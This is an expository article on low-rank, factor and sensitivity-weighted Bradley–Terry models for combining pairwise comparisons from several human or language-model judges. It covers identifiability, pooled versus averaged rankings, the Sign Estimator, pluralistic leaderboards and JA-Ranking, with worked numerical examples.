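# Low-rank and factor models of heterogeneous preferences in pairwise evaluation

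## Pairwise comparisons from several judges, and how they are scored

Pairwise evaluation ranks items by comparing them two at a time. A judge picks the better of two items, such as two answers to the same question. A statistical model then turns the wins and losses into scores, which determine the ranking. The method has a long history in psychology, sports and the study of voting, and it is now a standard way to compare large language models. The items may be models on a public leaderboard or single responses to one prompt, and the judges may be people or other language models.

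Some disagreement between judges is systematic. For example, one judge may reward correct code and another polished prose, and collecting more comparisons will not remove that difference. Low-rank and factor models describe such differences with a few patterns that the judges share. They are intermediate between two simpler approaches, treating all the comparisons as if one judge had made them and ranking the items separately for each judge.

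Evaluators now often use panels of language models as judges, because human judgments are slow and expensive and a single language-model judge has biases of its own. Jacovi, Wang, Alberti and colleagues (2025) found in *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* that language models rated their own outputs 3.23% higher on average, and they considered several judges essential when the judges are also among the systems being ranked. For the second version of that test, Tao, Das, Haas and colleagues (2025), in *The FACTS Leaderboard*, average the grades of one judge from Google and one from OpenAI. Both versions grade single responses instead of comparing pairs, but the reason for a panel is the same. On a different test, which has short factual answers with a known key, however, Tao and colleagues got the same ranking from a mixed panel as from Gemini 2.5 Pro alone, and kept the single judge. A bigger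 panel also does not bring proportionally more information. The nine judges that Kohli (2026) studied in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* shared so many errors that they were worth about two independent votes.

### From verdicts to counts

The choice of judge can matter a great deal on open-ended questions. In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, Han and Kim (2026) took 4,000 "battles" between nine systems from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors see answers from two anonymous language models and vote for one. Five language models judged every battle twice, with the order of the answers swapped the second time because a judge may favour whichever answer comes first. If a judge picked the same system both times, that system won. Any other result was a tie, which counted as half a win for each system.

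Nine systems make 36 pairs. The rankings from Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite each put 34 of those pairs in the same order as the human Arena voters did. The ranking from GPT-6 Luna matched on only 21, and a random ordering would match on about 18. (Kendall's tau, the usual measure of agreement between two rankings, was 0.89 for the first two judges and 0.17 for Luna.) The ranking therefore depends on who is judging, but these figures do not show which judge is right, because agreement with Arena voters partly reflects shared taste.

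After this kind of processing, the data consist of counts. For judge $k$ and items $i$ and $j$, let $n_{kij}$ be the number of times the judge compared the two items and $Y_{kij}$ the number of times it preferred $i$. If judge 1 compared A with B 100 times and preferred A 73 times, then $n_{1AB}=100$ and $Y_{1AB}=73$. When the items are language models, the 100 comparisons usually come from different prompts, but the counts don't record which prompt led to which preference. If a judge prefers A on coding questions and B on everything else, the counts show only its average preference across all the prompts.

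### The Bradley–Terry model

The usual route from counts to scores is the Bradley–Terry model. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, trace it to a 1929 paper by Zermelo and to Bradley and Terry, who formalised it in 1952. Each item has a score, and the probability that $i$ beats $j$ depends only on the difference between their scores:

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \sigma(s_i - s_j) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(s_i-s_j)}}$$

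The logistic function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability. Two items with equal scores each win half the time, and each extra unit of difference multiplies the higher-scoring item's odds of winning by about 2.7. Suppose four items A, B, C and D have scores 1.5, 0.5, −0.5 and −1.5. A leads B by 1, so A beats B with probability 0.73. A leads C by 2 and D by 3, so it beats them with probabilities 0.88 and 0.95.

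To fit the model, the analyst finds the scores that make the observed counts most probable, a method called maximum likelihood. If there are only two items and A won 73 of 100 comparisons, the best estimate of the difference between their scores is $\log(73/27)$, or about 1. With three items, the model may not be able to match every result exactly. If A beats B 73% of the time and B beats C 73% of the time, the model implies that A beats C 88% of the time. If A won only 80% of its comparisons with C, the fitted scores will be a compromise between the three results.

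This is a strong assumption. Twenty items make 190 pairs, whose probabilities could in principle take any values, but the Bradley–Terry model has to produce them all from 20 scores. As Fang and colleagues point out, it cannot represent rock-paper-scissors cycles. The models for several judges keep this assumption for each judge (or group of judges) and relax only the assumption that all judges share the same scores.

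Developers also use the same formula to train chatbots. They fit it with single responses as the items, then train a language model to produce responses with high scores (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*).

### Centring, and why the comparison graph must be connected

Adding 10 to all four scores in the example gives A 11.5 and B 10.5, but the difference is still 1 and every probability is unchanged. Comparisons therefore cannot determine the overall level of the scores, however many are collected. The standard remedy is centring, which requires the scores to add up to zero, as the four above already do. Centring leaves $N-1$ free numbers for $N$ items, because the last score follows from the others.

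A centred score is therefore relative to the field, and adding a very weak item to the pool raises every other item's score. For the same reason, pairwise data cannot show whether a judge is lenient or harsh, since leniency would add the same amount to every score. The data do determine how far apart the scores are, because doubling all four scores would raise A's chance against B from 0.73 to 0.88.

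Centring fixes only one constant, which is enough only if the comparison graph is connected. This graph has a point for each item and a line between any two items that a judge has compared. It is connected if a chain of comparisons links every item to every other. Suppose there are four items, and the judges compared only A with B and C with D. Adding 10 to the scores of A and B alone would not change the probability of any outcome in these comparisons, so the data cannot determine whether A is better than C.

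*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), a critique of Chatbot Arena, simulated 2,000 battles among seven imaginary language models with known skill. When the battles linked all seven, the fitted ranking closely followed the true one. When the schedule split the graph, the fitted ranking misplaced four of them. The software produced a complete ranking both times, so a reader might not notice the problem from the output. The paper warns that Chatbot Arena's frequent removal of older language models could split its graph in the same way.

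Even a connected graph does not guarantee finite scores. If A wins every comparison, raising A's score always improves the fit, so no finite estimate exists. Fang and colleagues give the exact condition, which Ford proved in 1957. Scores are finite exactly when, however one divides the items into two groups, each group has at least one win over the other. Han and Kim avoided the problem by adding half a win in each direction for every pair they had data on. Other analysts add a penalty on large scores. A penalty also produces scores for a disconnected graph, but then the penalty alone determines the gap between the separate parts.

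Estimating a separate ranking for each judge requires each judge's comparison graph to be connected, so with 20 items each judge must compare at least 19 different pairs. A single shared ranking requires only that the judges' combined graph be connected. *Heterogeneous Judge-Aware Ranking with Sensitivity, Disagreement, and Confidence* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) bases its main theory on the stricter requirement and needs extra conditions to relax it.

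### The score matrix and its rank

The score matrix $S$ has a row for each of the $K$ judges and a column for each of the $N$ items. The entry $S_{ki}$ is judge $k$'s centred score for item $i$, and judge $k$ prefers $i$ to $j$ with probability $\sigma(S_{ki}-S_{kj})$. The analyst cannot observe $S$ directly and has to estimate it from the counts. Here is an invented example.

| | A | B | C | D |
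|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | 1.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −1.5 |
| Judge 2 | 3 | 1 | −1 | −3 |
| Judge 3 | 0.5 | 1.5 | −1.5 | −0.5 |
| Judge 4 | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |

Judge 2's row is twice judge 1's, so the two judges rank the answers in the same order, but judge 2 picks the higher-ranked answer more consistently. Judge 3 puts B above A and D above C. Judge 3's row is judge 1's row plus the pattern (−1, 1, −1, 1), and judge 4's row is judge 1's row plus half of that pattern. If B and D are the longer answers, the pattern can be read as a preference for length.

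Two patterns are thus enough to build all four rows, so the matrix has rank two. The rank is the smallest number of patterns that can produce every row when multiplied by numbers and added together. (Formally, a matrix has rank $r$ if its rows span an $r$-dimensional space.) *Exact Matrix Completion via Convex Optimization* (Candès and Recht, 2008) uses this definition, and its best-known example is Netflix's table of film ratings. That table may have approximately low rank, since it is commonly believed that only a few factors shape a person's taste in films. Pairwise evaluation provides only noisy comparisons between entries in the same row, whereas Netflix had some of the entries themselves.

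The two patterns are not unique. The rows of judges 1 and 3 could replace them as building blocks and produce exactly the same matrix. Giving a pattern a fixed meaning, such as "consensus", requires further conditions, which Yu and colleagues supply in their factor model, HJA.

### Five models as restrictions on one matrix

Each family of models restricts the form of $S$. The fewer free parameters (numbers estimated from the data) a family has, the tighter the restriction. The last two columns of the table are for 10 judges and 20 items, and the final column also assumes 1,900 comparisons in total.

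| Model | Restriction on $S$ | Free parameters | For 10 judges, 20 items | Comparisons per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled | All rows equal | $N-1$ | 19 | 100 |
| Sensitivity-only | Rows are multiples of one vector | $K+N-2$ | 28 | 68 |
| Two clusters | Two distinct rows | $2(N-1)$ | 38, plus group labels | 50 |
| Low rank, $r=2$ | Rows mix two patterns | $r(K+N-1-r)$ | 54 | 35 |
| Separate fits | None | $K(N-1)$ | 190 | 10 |

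The pooled model has one set of centred scores, hence 19 parameters. In the sensitivity-only model, each judge also has a positive sensitivity $\gamma_k$, and $S_{ki}=\gamma_k s_i$. *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth* (Xu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) introduced a model of this kind, JA-Ranking. Ten sensitivities and 19 scores make 29 parameters, but only 28 are free, because doubling all the scores and halving all the sensitivities leaves every $S_{ki}$ unchanged. The sensitivity-only model can describe judges 1 and 2 in the invented example but not judge 3, because multiplying a row by a positive number never changes the order of the items.

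A cluster model sorts the judges into groups and gives each group its own scores, so two groups need 38 scores. The model also needs a group label for each judge. These labels are discrete, and there are 511 ways to divide ten judges into two non-empty groups.

For rank two, start with two patterns of 19 free numbers each and two weights for each of the ten judges, which makes 58. Because one can exchange the patterns for mixtures of themselves and adjust the weights to match, four of these numbers are redundant, and 54 remain. *Fast and Near-Optimal Matrix Completion via Randomized Basis Pursuit* (2009) derives the general formula, $r(m+n-r)$ for a matrix with $m$ rows and $n$ columns; centring reduces the 20 columns to 19 free ones. With $r=1$ the formula gives 28, the count for the sensitivity-only model, which is no accident, since that model is a rank-one matrix with positive weights.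 With $r=10$, the highest rank that ten rows allow, it gives 190, the count for separate fits. (That 20 items also make 190 pairs is a coincidence.)

The pooled model is a special case of the sensitivity-only model and of the two-cluster model, which are both special cases of the rank-two model. Neither the sensitivity-only model nor the two-cluster model contains the other. The two-cluster model allows judges to reverse each other's order but makes everyone within a cluster identical, while the sensitivity-only model allows ten degrees of sharpness but only one order.

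### Bias against noise

The least restrictive model can represent any set of Bradley–Terry judges, but its estimates are noisy because it estimates each judge's scores separately. For two evenly matched items, the standard error of the estimated score difference (the typical size of the error due to chance) is about $2/\sqrt{n}$ after $n$ direct comparisons. If ten judges compare the pair ten times each, the pooled estimate uses 100 comparisons and has a standard error of 0.2, while each judge's separate estimate uses 10 and has a standard error of 0.63. A true difference of 0.5 is 2.5 times the pooled standard error but smaller than the standard error for a single judge.

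Pooling has the opposite problem: bias, which more data will not remove. The four invented judges prefer A to B with probabilities 0.73, 0.88, 0.27 and 0.50. If they contribute equally, A wins about 60% of the combined comparisons, which matches none of the four judges. More comparisons would only make the estimate of that 60% more precise. Xu and colleagues describe such rankings as becoming "more confidently wrong". In their simulations, where the judges differed in sensitivity, the pooled model's 95% confidence intervals contained the true scores less often as the number of comparisons grew.

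Yu and colleagues show both problems in a simulation with four judges and eight items, in which the judges differed in sensitivity and along one other pattern. As comparisons accumulated, the pooled and sensitivity-only fits converged to the wrong score matrix. Fitting each judge separately and then reducing the result to low rank gave noisier scores than fitting the low-rank structure from the start. Because the data were simulated from the model that did best, this is evidence about how the methods compare when disagreement follows a few shared patterns, but not evidence that real judges disagree that way. If each of ten judges differs from the rest in its own way, a rank-two model will also be biased, and separate fits will do better given enough comparisons per judge.

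## Deciding what the ranking should represent

Comparisons from several judges can support at least four kinds of ranking. An analyst can fit one set of scores to all the comparisons (the pooled ranking), estimate each judge's scores and average them, rank the items separately for each group of judges, or produce a ranking for each judge. The analyst chooses among these targets before choosing a model. In their survey, Liu and colleagues treat this choice as the central statistical difficulty with heterogeneous feedback, ahead of fitting a richer model. They leave open which targets can be determined from sparse and conflicting comparisons.

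### One expert and two generalists

Yu and colleagues give a small example in which the choice matters. Three judges, one coding expert and two generalists, compare three answers to a coding problem. Answer A works but explains little, B reads well but has a hidden bug that stops it working, and C leaves part of the problem unsolved. The first three rows below are the score matrix, and the last two are derived from it.

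| | A | B | C | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding expert | 1 | 0.5 | −1.5 | A, B, C |
| Generalist 1 | −0.5 | 1.25 | −0.75 | B, A, C |
| Generalist 2 | −0.5 | 1.25 | −0.75 | B, A, C |
| Average of the three | 0 | 1 | −1 | B, A, C |
| Pooled fit | −0.02 | 0.91 | −0.89 | B, A, C |

The expert scores A half a point above B, and so prefers A with probability $\sigma(0.5)=0.62$. Each generalist scores A 1.75 points below B, and so prefers A with probability $\sigma(-1.75)=0.15$. If all three make the same number of comparisons, the pooled probability that A beats B is

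$$\frac{0.62+0.15+0.15}{3}\approx 0.31$$

and the pooled ranking puts the broken answer first.

More data will not remove this bias. The 95% confidence interval for A's pooled win rate would run from about 0.25 to 0.36 after 300 comparisons of A with B, and from 0.30 to 0.31 after 30,000. It narrows around the rate at which A wins with a judge picked at random from this panel. Someone who wants working code needs the expert's rate of 0.62, so the extra comparisons would only make the wrong answer look more certain.

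B still leads by a full point if we average the judges' scores instead. HJA, the factor model of Yu and colleagues, uses this average as its consensus and records the expert's departure from it separately. Unlike the average, the pooled fit weights judges by how many comparisons they made. If the expert made 80% of the comparisons and nobody's preferences changed, the pooled fit would rank A first, while the average would still rank B first.

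### Errors and tastes

In the coding example, the raters disagree because the generalists missed the bug that stops B from working. Suppose instead that the three answers are wedding toasts, where A is dry, B is warm and C is unfinished, and that three guests have the same scores as the coding raters. None of the guests is mistaken, including the one who prefers A.

Comparisons alone cannot separate these two situations, however many the judges make. Every probability in the model depends only on the score matrix, which is the same for the code and for the toasts, so any set of counts is equally likely in both cases. Counting how many judges agree does not settle it either, since two generalists can share a blind spot, and the nine judges in Kohli's study shared many. Repeating a comparison tests whether a judge is consistent, but not whether the judge is right.

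Real data mix the two kinds of disagreement. Liu and colleagues write that human raters differ in expertise, attention, values and consistency. Of these, only differences in values are clearly a matter of taste. One of their examples comes from PRISM, a dataset of people's preferences among chatbot answers. Two chatbots were asked who the president of South Africa is. One answered Jacob Zuma, and the other named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking the latest sources. The rater preferred the second answer, but the vote does not show whether the correct name or the caution decided it.

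Separating errors from differences in taste takes evidence from outside the comparisons. The analyst can run the code, consult an answer key, or show a bug to judges who missed it and ask them to judge again, since people tend to correct an error once they see it but keep their tastes. If the judges disagree about a fact, the ranking should represent that fact, and a judge with a good record on it deserves more weight than a majority without one. If they differ only in taste, the analyst needs either several rankings or a defensible rule for combining them. Some cases are awkward, such as a language model that favours other models from its own developer. This looks like a taste in the comparison counts, but few leaderboard readers would want the ranking to represent it.

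### What a pooled fit estimates

Even if every judge follows a Bradley–Terry model exactly, the pooled comparisons usually do not. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, give the exact condition for the pooled comparisons to follow one: each response can be assigned a positive number so that the odds of one response beating another equal the ratio of their numbers. In the coding example, the pooled odds are 0.44 for A against B and 7.39 for B against C. Under the condition, the odds for A against C would be the product of these, about 3.3, which gives A a 77% chance of winning, but A wins 68% of those comparisons.

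The pooled ranking still has a definite meaning. Maximum likelihood chooses the scores so that each item's predicted number of wins equals its actual number. If the judges compare every pair equally often, items with more wins therefore get higher scores. The ranking then matches the Borda count, an 18th-century voting rule, and orders items by their chance of beating a randomly chosen rival. In the example, that chance is 79% for B, 49% for A and 22% for C. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) traces the result to Zermelo, although the early versions assumed the Bradley–Terry model was true.

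If some pairs are compared more often than others, the pooled ranking also depends on how often each pair is compared. LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena) corrects for this by giving more weight to comparisons of rarely sampled pairs.

### Why the pooled ranking can differ from the average preference

Many researchers prefer to rank items by the average of everyone's scores, which economists call utilities. The usual justification is a theorem that John Harsanyi published in 1955. Roughly, it assumes that individuals and society both rank lotteries over outcomes rationally, and that society is indifferent between two lotteries whenever every individual is. If everyone also counts equally, society must rank outcomes by the sum of individual utilities. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025) adopt this target in *The Sign Estimator*, but note that their utilities describe outcomes known with certainty,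 not the lotteries in Harsanyi's theorem.

They also show that a pooled fit can reverse the ranking by average preference. In one version of their example, 70% of people prefer X to Y by 1 point and the other 30% prefer Y to X by 10 points, so Y is ahead by 2.3 points on average. But X wins 73% of the first group's comparisons and almost none of the second group's. That comes to 51% overall, so the pooled ranking puts X first.

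The cause is the shape of the logistic function. Someone who prefers Y by 3 points already chooses it 95% of the time, so a preference of 10 points can raise that by at most 5 percentage points. Strong and very strong preferences therefore produce nearly the same votes. Aouad and colleagues analyze the case where scores are linear in some features of the responses and the differences in those features are normally distributed. The pooled fit then recovers an average of people's preferences, weighted by the average variance of each person's choices. A choice made with probability $p$ has variance $p(1-p)$, which is 0.25 for a coin flip and 0.05 for someone who picks the same side 95% of the time, so the most decisive people get the least weight.

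If each person makes only one comparison, no method can in general recover a population's average preferences. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) prove in *Distortion of AI Alignment* that two populations with different average preferences can produce identical votes. They describe the pooled scores as the utilities of a "mythical user", whose preferences may differ from the real users' average.

Repeated comparisons help because they show how strong each preference is. In *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, Aiyer and Shao (2026) show that the number of times the same person must compare the same two models on the same task depends on the smallest gap in average utility that the ranking has to resolve. With a simple average of maximum-likelihood estimates (kept within the possible range of utilities), a gap ten times smaller can require a hundred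 times as many repeats. Better estimators need only a fixed number of extra repeats for each tenfold reduction, and they prove that no method can improve on that rate. One of their methods varies the number of repeats at random. It used between 1 and 2.24 on average in one set of simulations, although it must be able to use more in some cases.

All of these arguments assume that a large score difference reflects a strong preference. In the Bradley–Terry model, a large difference means only that the judge chooses consistently. Consistency measures strength only if everyone's choices are equally noisy, as this literature assumes. That assumption is doubtful for language models, because a model may be consistent only because of a setting that makes it return the same verdict every time. Repeating a comparison with such a judge adds no information, and averaging raw scores gives the most consistent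 judge the most influence. For language-model panels, the average of the scores is therefore not obviously a better target than the pooled ranking.

### The Sign Estimator

Aouad and colleagues avoid the impossibility result by assuming that tastes are symmetric around the average. For any item, people who score it a given amount above the average must be as common as people who score it the same amount below. Suppose the average person puts X ahead of Y by $t$ points. Each individual's lead for X is then $t$ plus a deviation that is as likely to be positive as negative. If $t$ is zero, the deviations cancel and X wins exactly half of its comparisons with Y. Raising $t$ above zero makes every individual more likely to choose X, so X wins more than half. The majority on each pair therefore agrees with the average preference.

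The Sign Estimator fits only the direction of each comparison, choosing scores that place the winner above the loser as often as possible. Maximum likelihood also fits how often each item wins. The estimator doesn't require data on which person made which comparison, and using it in a reward-model training pipeline means changing only the loss function.

Finding the method's exact optimum is computationally intractable in general, so Aouad and colleagues optimise a smooth approximation. For scores that are linear in the features, they prove that the error shrinks with the cube root of the number of comparisons, so halving the error takes about eight times as much data, compared with four times for most standard estimators.

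They tested the method on 200 simulated people. Each was a "digital twin", a language model (GPT-4o-mini) prompted with a summary of a real American's answers to about 500 survey questions. The twins gave their preferences on 43,834 pairs of chatbot answers, from which Aouad and colleagues estimated each twin's utilities and the true average. They then simulated votes and compared the two estimators:

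| | Pooled fit | Sign Estimator |
|---|---|---|
| Angle between estimated and true average preference | 63° | 41° |
| Pairs ordered differently from the true average | 12% | 8% |
| The same, with twelve times the variance between people | 18% | 11% |

The simulated tastes were not symmetric, so the method tolerates some departure from its assumption of symmetry. It also beat an algorithm that sorted people into two, three or five groups and fitted each group separately, even though that algorithm used information about who had voted. However, an error of 41° is still large, and these results come from simulated people.

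Symmetry also fails in the 70/30 example, where the Sign Estimator gives the same wrong answer as the pooled fit. It places X above Y because that order agrees with 51% of the comparisons. The method corrects distortions that arise when one set of scores has to fit many pairs at once, but it cannot account for a minority that cares far more than the majority.

### Pluralistic Leaderboards

Even a well-estimated average can leave a large group with nothing it likes. *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues, 2026) keeps a single published ranking but changes what it has to achieve. The paper starts from two imaginary populations that rank six language models, a to f. In the divided population, 60% of users rank them a, b, c, d, e, f and the other 40% rank them in reverse order. The mixed population has ten equal groups with varied rankings, and every user's favourite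 is a, b or c.

Both populations produce the same result for every pair (a beats b 60% of the time, and so on), so a pooled fit ranks the models from a to f in both. Someone who tries only the top three models is well served in the mixed population, but in the divided one, those are the three models that 40% of users like least. Telling the populations apart requires several votes linked to each user, because in the divided population anyone who prefers a to b also prefers c to d.

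Their requirement, local stability, comes from the theory of electing committees. For every $k$, the top $k$ models form a committee, and at most $1/k$ of users may prefer the same outside model to every member. The pooled ranking of the divided population fails at $k=3$, because 40% of users prefer f to all of a, b and c, which is more than the one third allowed. Moving f up to second place satisfies the requirement at every $k$, since each user then has a favourite in the top two.

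To build such a ranking, Haghtalab and colleagues adapt an algorithm for choosing committees, which works in rounds:

1. Draw a sample of users whom the models chosen so far do not satisfy.
2. Construct a lottery over small committees that is approximately stable for those users.
3. Choose the committee in the lottery that leaves the fewest of them unsatisfied, and add its models. (A user counts as satisfied if the chosen committee's best model is at least as good, for that user, as the best model of a randomly drawn committee at least about a quarter of the time.)
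4. Repeat with the remaining users. The first round fills about half of the places, and each later round about half as many as the one before.

One version of the ranking joins together committees of size 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. Another adds a single model per round.

The proven guarantee is weak at the sizes that matter for a leaderboard. For a single committee, the share of users who prefer an outside model is at most roughly $16/k$. For a full ranking, the limit is about $64/k$, which rules nothing out until $k$ passes 64 because no share can exceed 100%. The evidence that the method works on ordinary leaderboards therefore comes from simulations.

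The most realistic simulation used the 20 highest-ranked models in a public LMArena dataset. Haghtalab and colleagues took the pooled ranking within each of the 20 largest prompt categories and generated users whose rankings scattered around these 20 centres. With little scatter, the overall Bradley–Terry ranking violated stability at $k=4$ and $k=5$. With moderate scatter it violated stability only at $k=5$, and with wide scatter it never did. Both new rankings were stable throughout.

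Their category rankings suggest why the pooled order failed. A preview version of Gemini 2.5 Pro came first in the two largest categories, which together held about 30% of the simulated users, but only sixth in the pooled ranking. That share is within the limit at $k=3$ (33%) but over it at $k=4$ (25%) and $k=5$ (20%). With little scatter, the new rankings moved the model up to second or third place. However, the disagreement is between kinds of prompt, which the simulation treats as separate groups of people. If the same people write code one day and letters the next, a separate leaderboard for each kind of prompt might serve them better.

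Stability requires much more data from each user. In one run on the LMArena simulation, Haghtalab and colleagues sampled 39,080 users for the version built from committees of doubling size, with a median of 24 comparisons per user and a maximum of 95. The version that adds one model at a time took 74,150 users, with a median of 5 and a maximum of 45. By contrast, Aiyer and Shao report that Chatbot Arena's dataset of January 2024 had fewer than three votes per user. The algorithms also choose each comparison based on earlier answers, so they cannot work directly with existing votes. They also assume that a user never gives inconsistent answers about the same two models.

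A stable ranking is also harder to interpret. In the divided population, f ranks second even though 60% of users prefer each of b, c, d and e to it. It ranks that high because a large group needs it near the top, so a reader who takes second place to mean second best will be misled. The method also orders the models without scoring them, so it doesn't show how far apart two models are. With a panel of language-model judges, representing every large faction makes sense if the judges stand in for groups of users. If they are there to find the correct answer, the method would rank a model near the top when a large faction of judges shares an error in its favor.

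### The case for a single ranking

Some decisions require a single ranking, such as when a company licenses one model for all its staff or a developer trains a model against a single reward. Somebody then has to combine the judges' preferences, and a published rule for doing so is easier to inspect than an informal compromise between several leaderboards.

The pooled ranking is also a reasonable rule, even when the Bradley–Terry model is false. An item's chance of beating a random rival is easy to explain and can be estimated from one vote per person. Gölz and colleagues bound how much average utility the pooled ranking can lose. They define a method's distortion as the worst-case ratio of the highest available average utility to the average utility of the method's choice. Utilities lie between 0 and 1, and a number $\beta$ sets how sharply choices follow them. At $\beta=5$, a person picks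 an item of utility 1 over an item of utility 0 more than 99% of the time.

With one comparison per person, every method has a distortion of at least about $\beta/2$, or 2.5 in this case. The Borda count's distortion is at least about $\beta$ for large $\beta$, and at most a constant times $\beta^2$. These losses could be large, but they do not grow with the number of items. In classical voting theory, where ballots do not show how strong preferences are, the unavoidable loss grows at least with the square root of the number of items. The maximal lotteries voting rule achieves the lowest possible distortion, about $\beta/2$, but it produces probabilities for choosing a winner rather than a ranking.

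The LMArena simulation also partly supports pooling. Even with the least scatter, the pooled ranking failed at only two values of $k$, and its top model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, came first in 10 of the 20 categories. Pooling does the most harm when large groups have opposite preferences, or when the best-informed judges are a minority.

An analyst who computes all four rankings can emphasise whichever one puts a favoured model highest. Choosing the target before fitting prevents this, and reporting the other rankings alongside it shows which conclusions depend on that choice. In the coding example, C ranks last under all four targets, so someone who only wants to discard the worst answer can use any of them, but whether A ranks above B depends on the target.

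## Weighting judges by how sharply they discriminate

A pooled fit counts every comparison equally, even if one judge reliably finds the better item and another is close to guessing. The simplest correction keeps a single ranking but gives each judge a sensitivity, a number that measures how closely that judge's choices follow the shared scores. The analyst estimates the sensitivities from the comparisons alone, and judges with higher sensitivity count for more.

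### From flipped labels to sensitivity

Researchers met this problem with paid online workers before they met it with language models. Chen, Bennett and colleagues (2013), in *Pairwise Ranking Aggregation in a Crowdsourced Setting*, introduced Crowd-BT, which treats a careless worker as someone who sometimes reports the opposite of the right answer. If $\eta_k$ is the probability that worker $k$ agrees with the true preference, then

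$$P(\text{worker } k \text{ prefers } i \text{ to } j)=\eta_k\,\sigma(s_i-s_j)+(1-\eta_k)\,\sigma(s_j-s_i)$$

A worker with $\eta_k=1$ follows the Bradley–Terry model exactly. A worker with $\eta_k=0.5$ is guessing, so their comparisons have no effect on the scores. A worker with $\eta_k$ near zero reverses almost every answer, and the fit corrects for this by flipping the answers back.

In this model, a worker with $\eta_k=0.8$ picks the better item at most 80% of the time, however obvious the choice. That suits people who click at random on some questions better than it suits a judge who struggles only with close calls. For the latter, it makes more sense to multiply the score gap by the judge's sensitivity, so that the judge is near chance on close pairs and almost always right on easy ones.

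Chen and colleagues compared the two ideas on 12,728 judgments by 624 workers, who decided which of two passages was harder to read. With each method at its best setting, Crowd-BT ordered 69.8% of document pairs correctly, compared with 68.2% for the pooled fit. An earlier model by Volkovs and Zemel, which lets the noise differ between workers, much as a sensitivity does, reached 68.6%.

According to Xu and colleagues, Otani and others used judge-specific sensitivities in 2016 to combine crowdworkers' comparisons of machine translation systems, but their method needed fixed reference systems for comparison. *Rank Aggregation via Heterogeneous Thurstone Preference Models* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2019) removed that requirement. In its model, a judge perceives each item's score with a random error divided by the judge's sensitivity $\gamma_k$. If the errors follow a Gumbel distribution (a bell-like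 curve with a longer right tail), the probability of preferring $i$ to $j$ is exactly $\sigma(\gamma_k(s_i-s_j))$. The model also allows negative sensitivities, for judges who try to reverse the ranking.

In one simulation, three sharp judges and six near-guessers compared 20 items. Kendall's tau with the true ranking was 0.88 for the pooled fit and 0.96 for the sensitivity model. When a third of the judges reversed their preferences, the pooled fit dropped to 0.61 and the sensitivity model stayed at 0.97. Crowd-BT performed almost identically to the sensitivity model in both cases.

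The two approaches also perform similarly on real data. On the reading-difficulty comparisons, Jin and colleagues report a tau of 0.376 for their model, 0.374 for Crowd-BT and 0.347 for the pooled fit. They also asked 199 workers to compare the populations of 15 countries, and got taus of 0.790, 0.771 and 0.752. Fifteen countries make only 105 pairs, so each of those differences is equivalent to one pair changing order. Accounting for differences between judges seems to help a little, but the choice of formula matters less.

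### JA-Ranking

JA-Ranking, the method of Xu and colleagues, applies the same formula to language-model judges:

$$P(\text{judge } k \text{ prefers } i \text{ to } j)=\sigma\big(\gamma_k(s_i-s_j)\big),\qquad \gamma_k>0$$

In one panel of eight judges, Kimi K2 Thinking Turbo had the highest sensitivity, 3.511, and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B had the lowest, 0.046. If two items are 0.5 apart, the Kimi judge picks the better one with probability $\sigma(3.511\times0.5)=0.85$, and the DeepSeek judge does so with probability $\sigma(0.046\times0.5)=0.51$.

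Only the product of sensitivity and score gap affects the probabilities, so the model needs a rule to fix the scale. JA-Ranking centres the scores, as usual, and also requires the logarithms of the sensitivities to sum to zero, which makes their geometric mean 1. In the invented score matrix, judge 1's row was (1.5, 0.5, −0.5, −1.5) and judge 2's was twice that. For a panel of just these two judges, the rule gives sensitivities of 0.71 and 1.41 and shared scores of about (2.12, 0.71, −0.71, −2.12). Multiplying the shared scores by each judge's sensitivity gives back the original rows.

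Xu and colleagues prove that nothing else is left undetermined, provided at least two items have different scores. Suppose two sets of parameters produce the same probability for every judge and pair. The logistic function is strictly increasing, so each judge's sensitivity times each score gap must also be the same in both sets. If judge $k$ has sensitivity $\gamma_k$ in the old set and $\gamma'_k$ in the new one, the new scores must therefore be the old scores stretched by $\gamma_k/\gamma'_k$ and perhaps shifted. But all the judges share the same new scores, so the stretch has to be the same for everyone. Centring rules out the shift, and fixing the geometric mean rules out the stretch. (If every item had the same score, all choices would be coin flips and the sensitivities could be anything.)

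A judge's sensitivity is therefore relative to the rest of the panel. Removing the DeepSeek judge would hardly affect the ranking, since its choices were close to random. But the other seven sensitivities have a geometric mean of about 1.55, so the rule would divide them all by that amount. Kimi's sensitivity would fall from 3.511 to about 2.3 without any change in its behaviour.

### How the fit weights each judge

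The log-likelihood adds up the log-probability of every observed choice:

$$\ell(s,\gamma)=\sum_k\sum_{i<j}\Big[Y_{kij}\log P_{kij}+(n_{kij}-Y_{kij})\log(1-P_{kij})\Big]$$

Here $P_{kij}$ is the model's probability that judge $k$ prefers $i$ to $j$, and a tie counts as half a win for each side. At the maximum, every item $i$ satisfies

$$\sum_k\gamma_k\sum_{j\neq i}\big(Y_{kij}-n_{kij}P_{kij}\big)=0$$

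Like the pooled fit, JA-Ranking matches predicted wins to actual wins, except that a win awarded by judge $k$ counts $\gamma_k$ times.

The sensitivities have a similar condition. The fit raises a judge's sensitivity if the judge picks the higher-scoring item more often than the model predicts, and lowers it if the judge does so less often. The panel's shared scores determine which item is higher-scoring, so sensitivity measures how decisively a judge follows the panel. Xu and colleagues state that it does not measure correctness. If most of the panel has the same blind spot, the judges who share it will tend to raise each other's weights.

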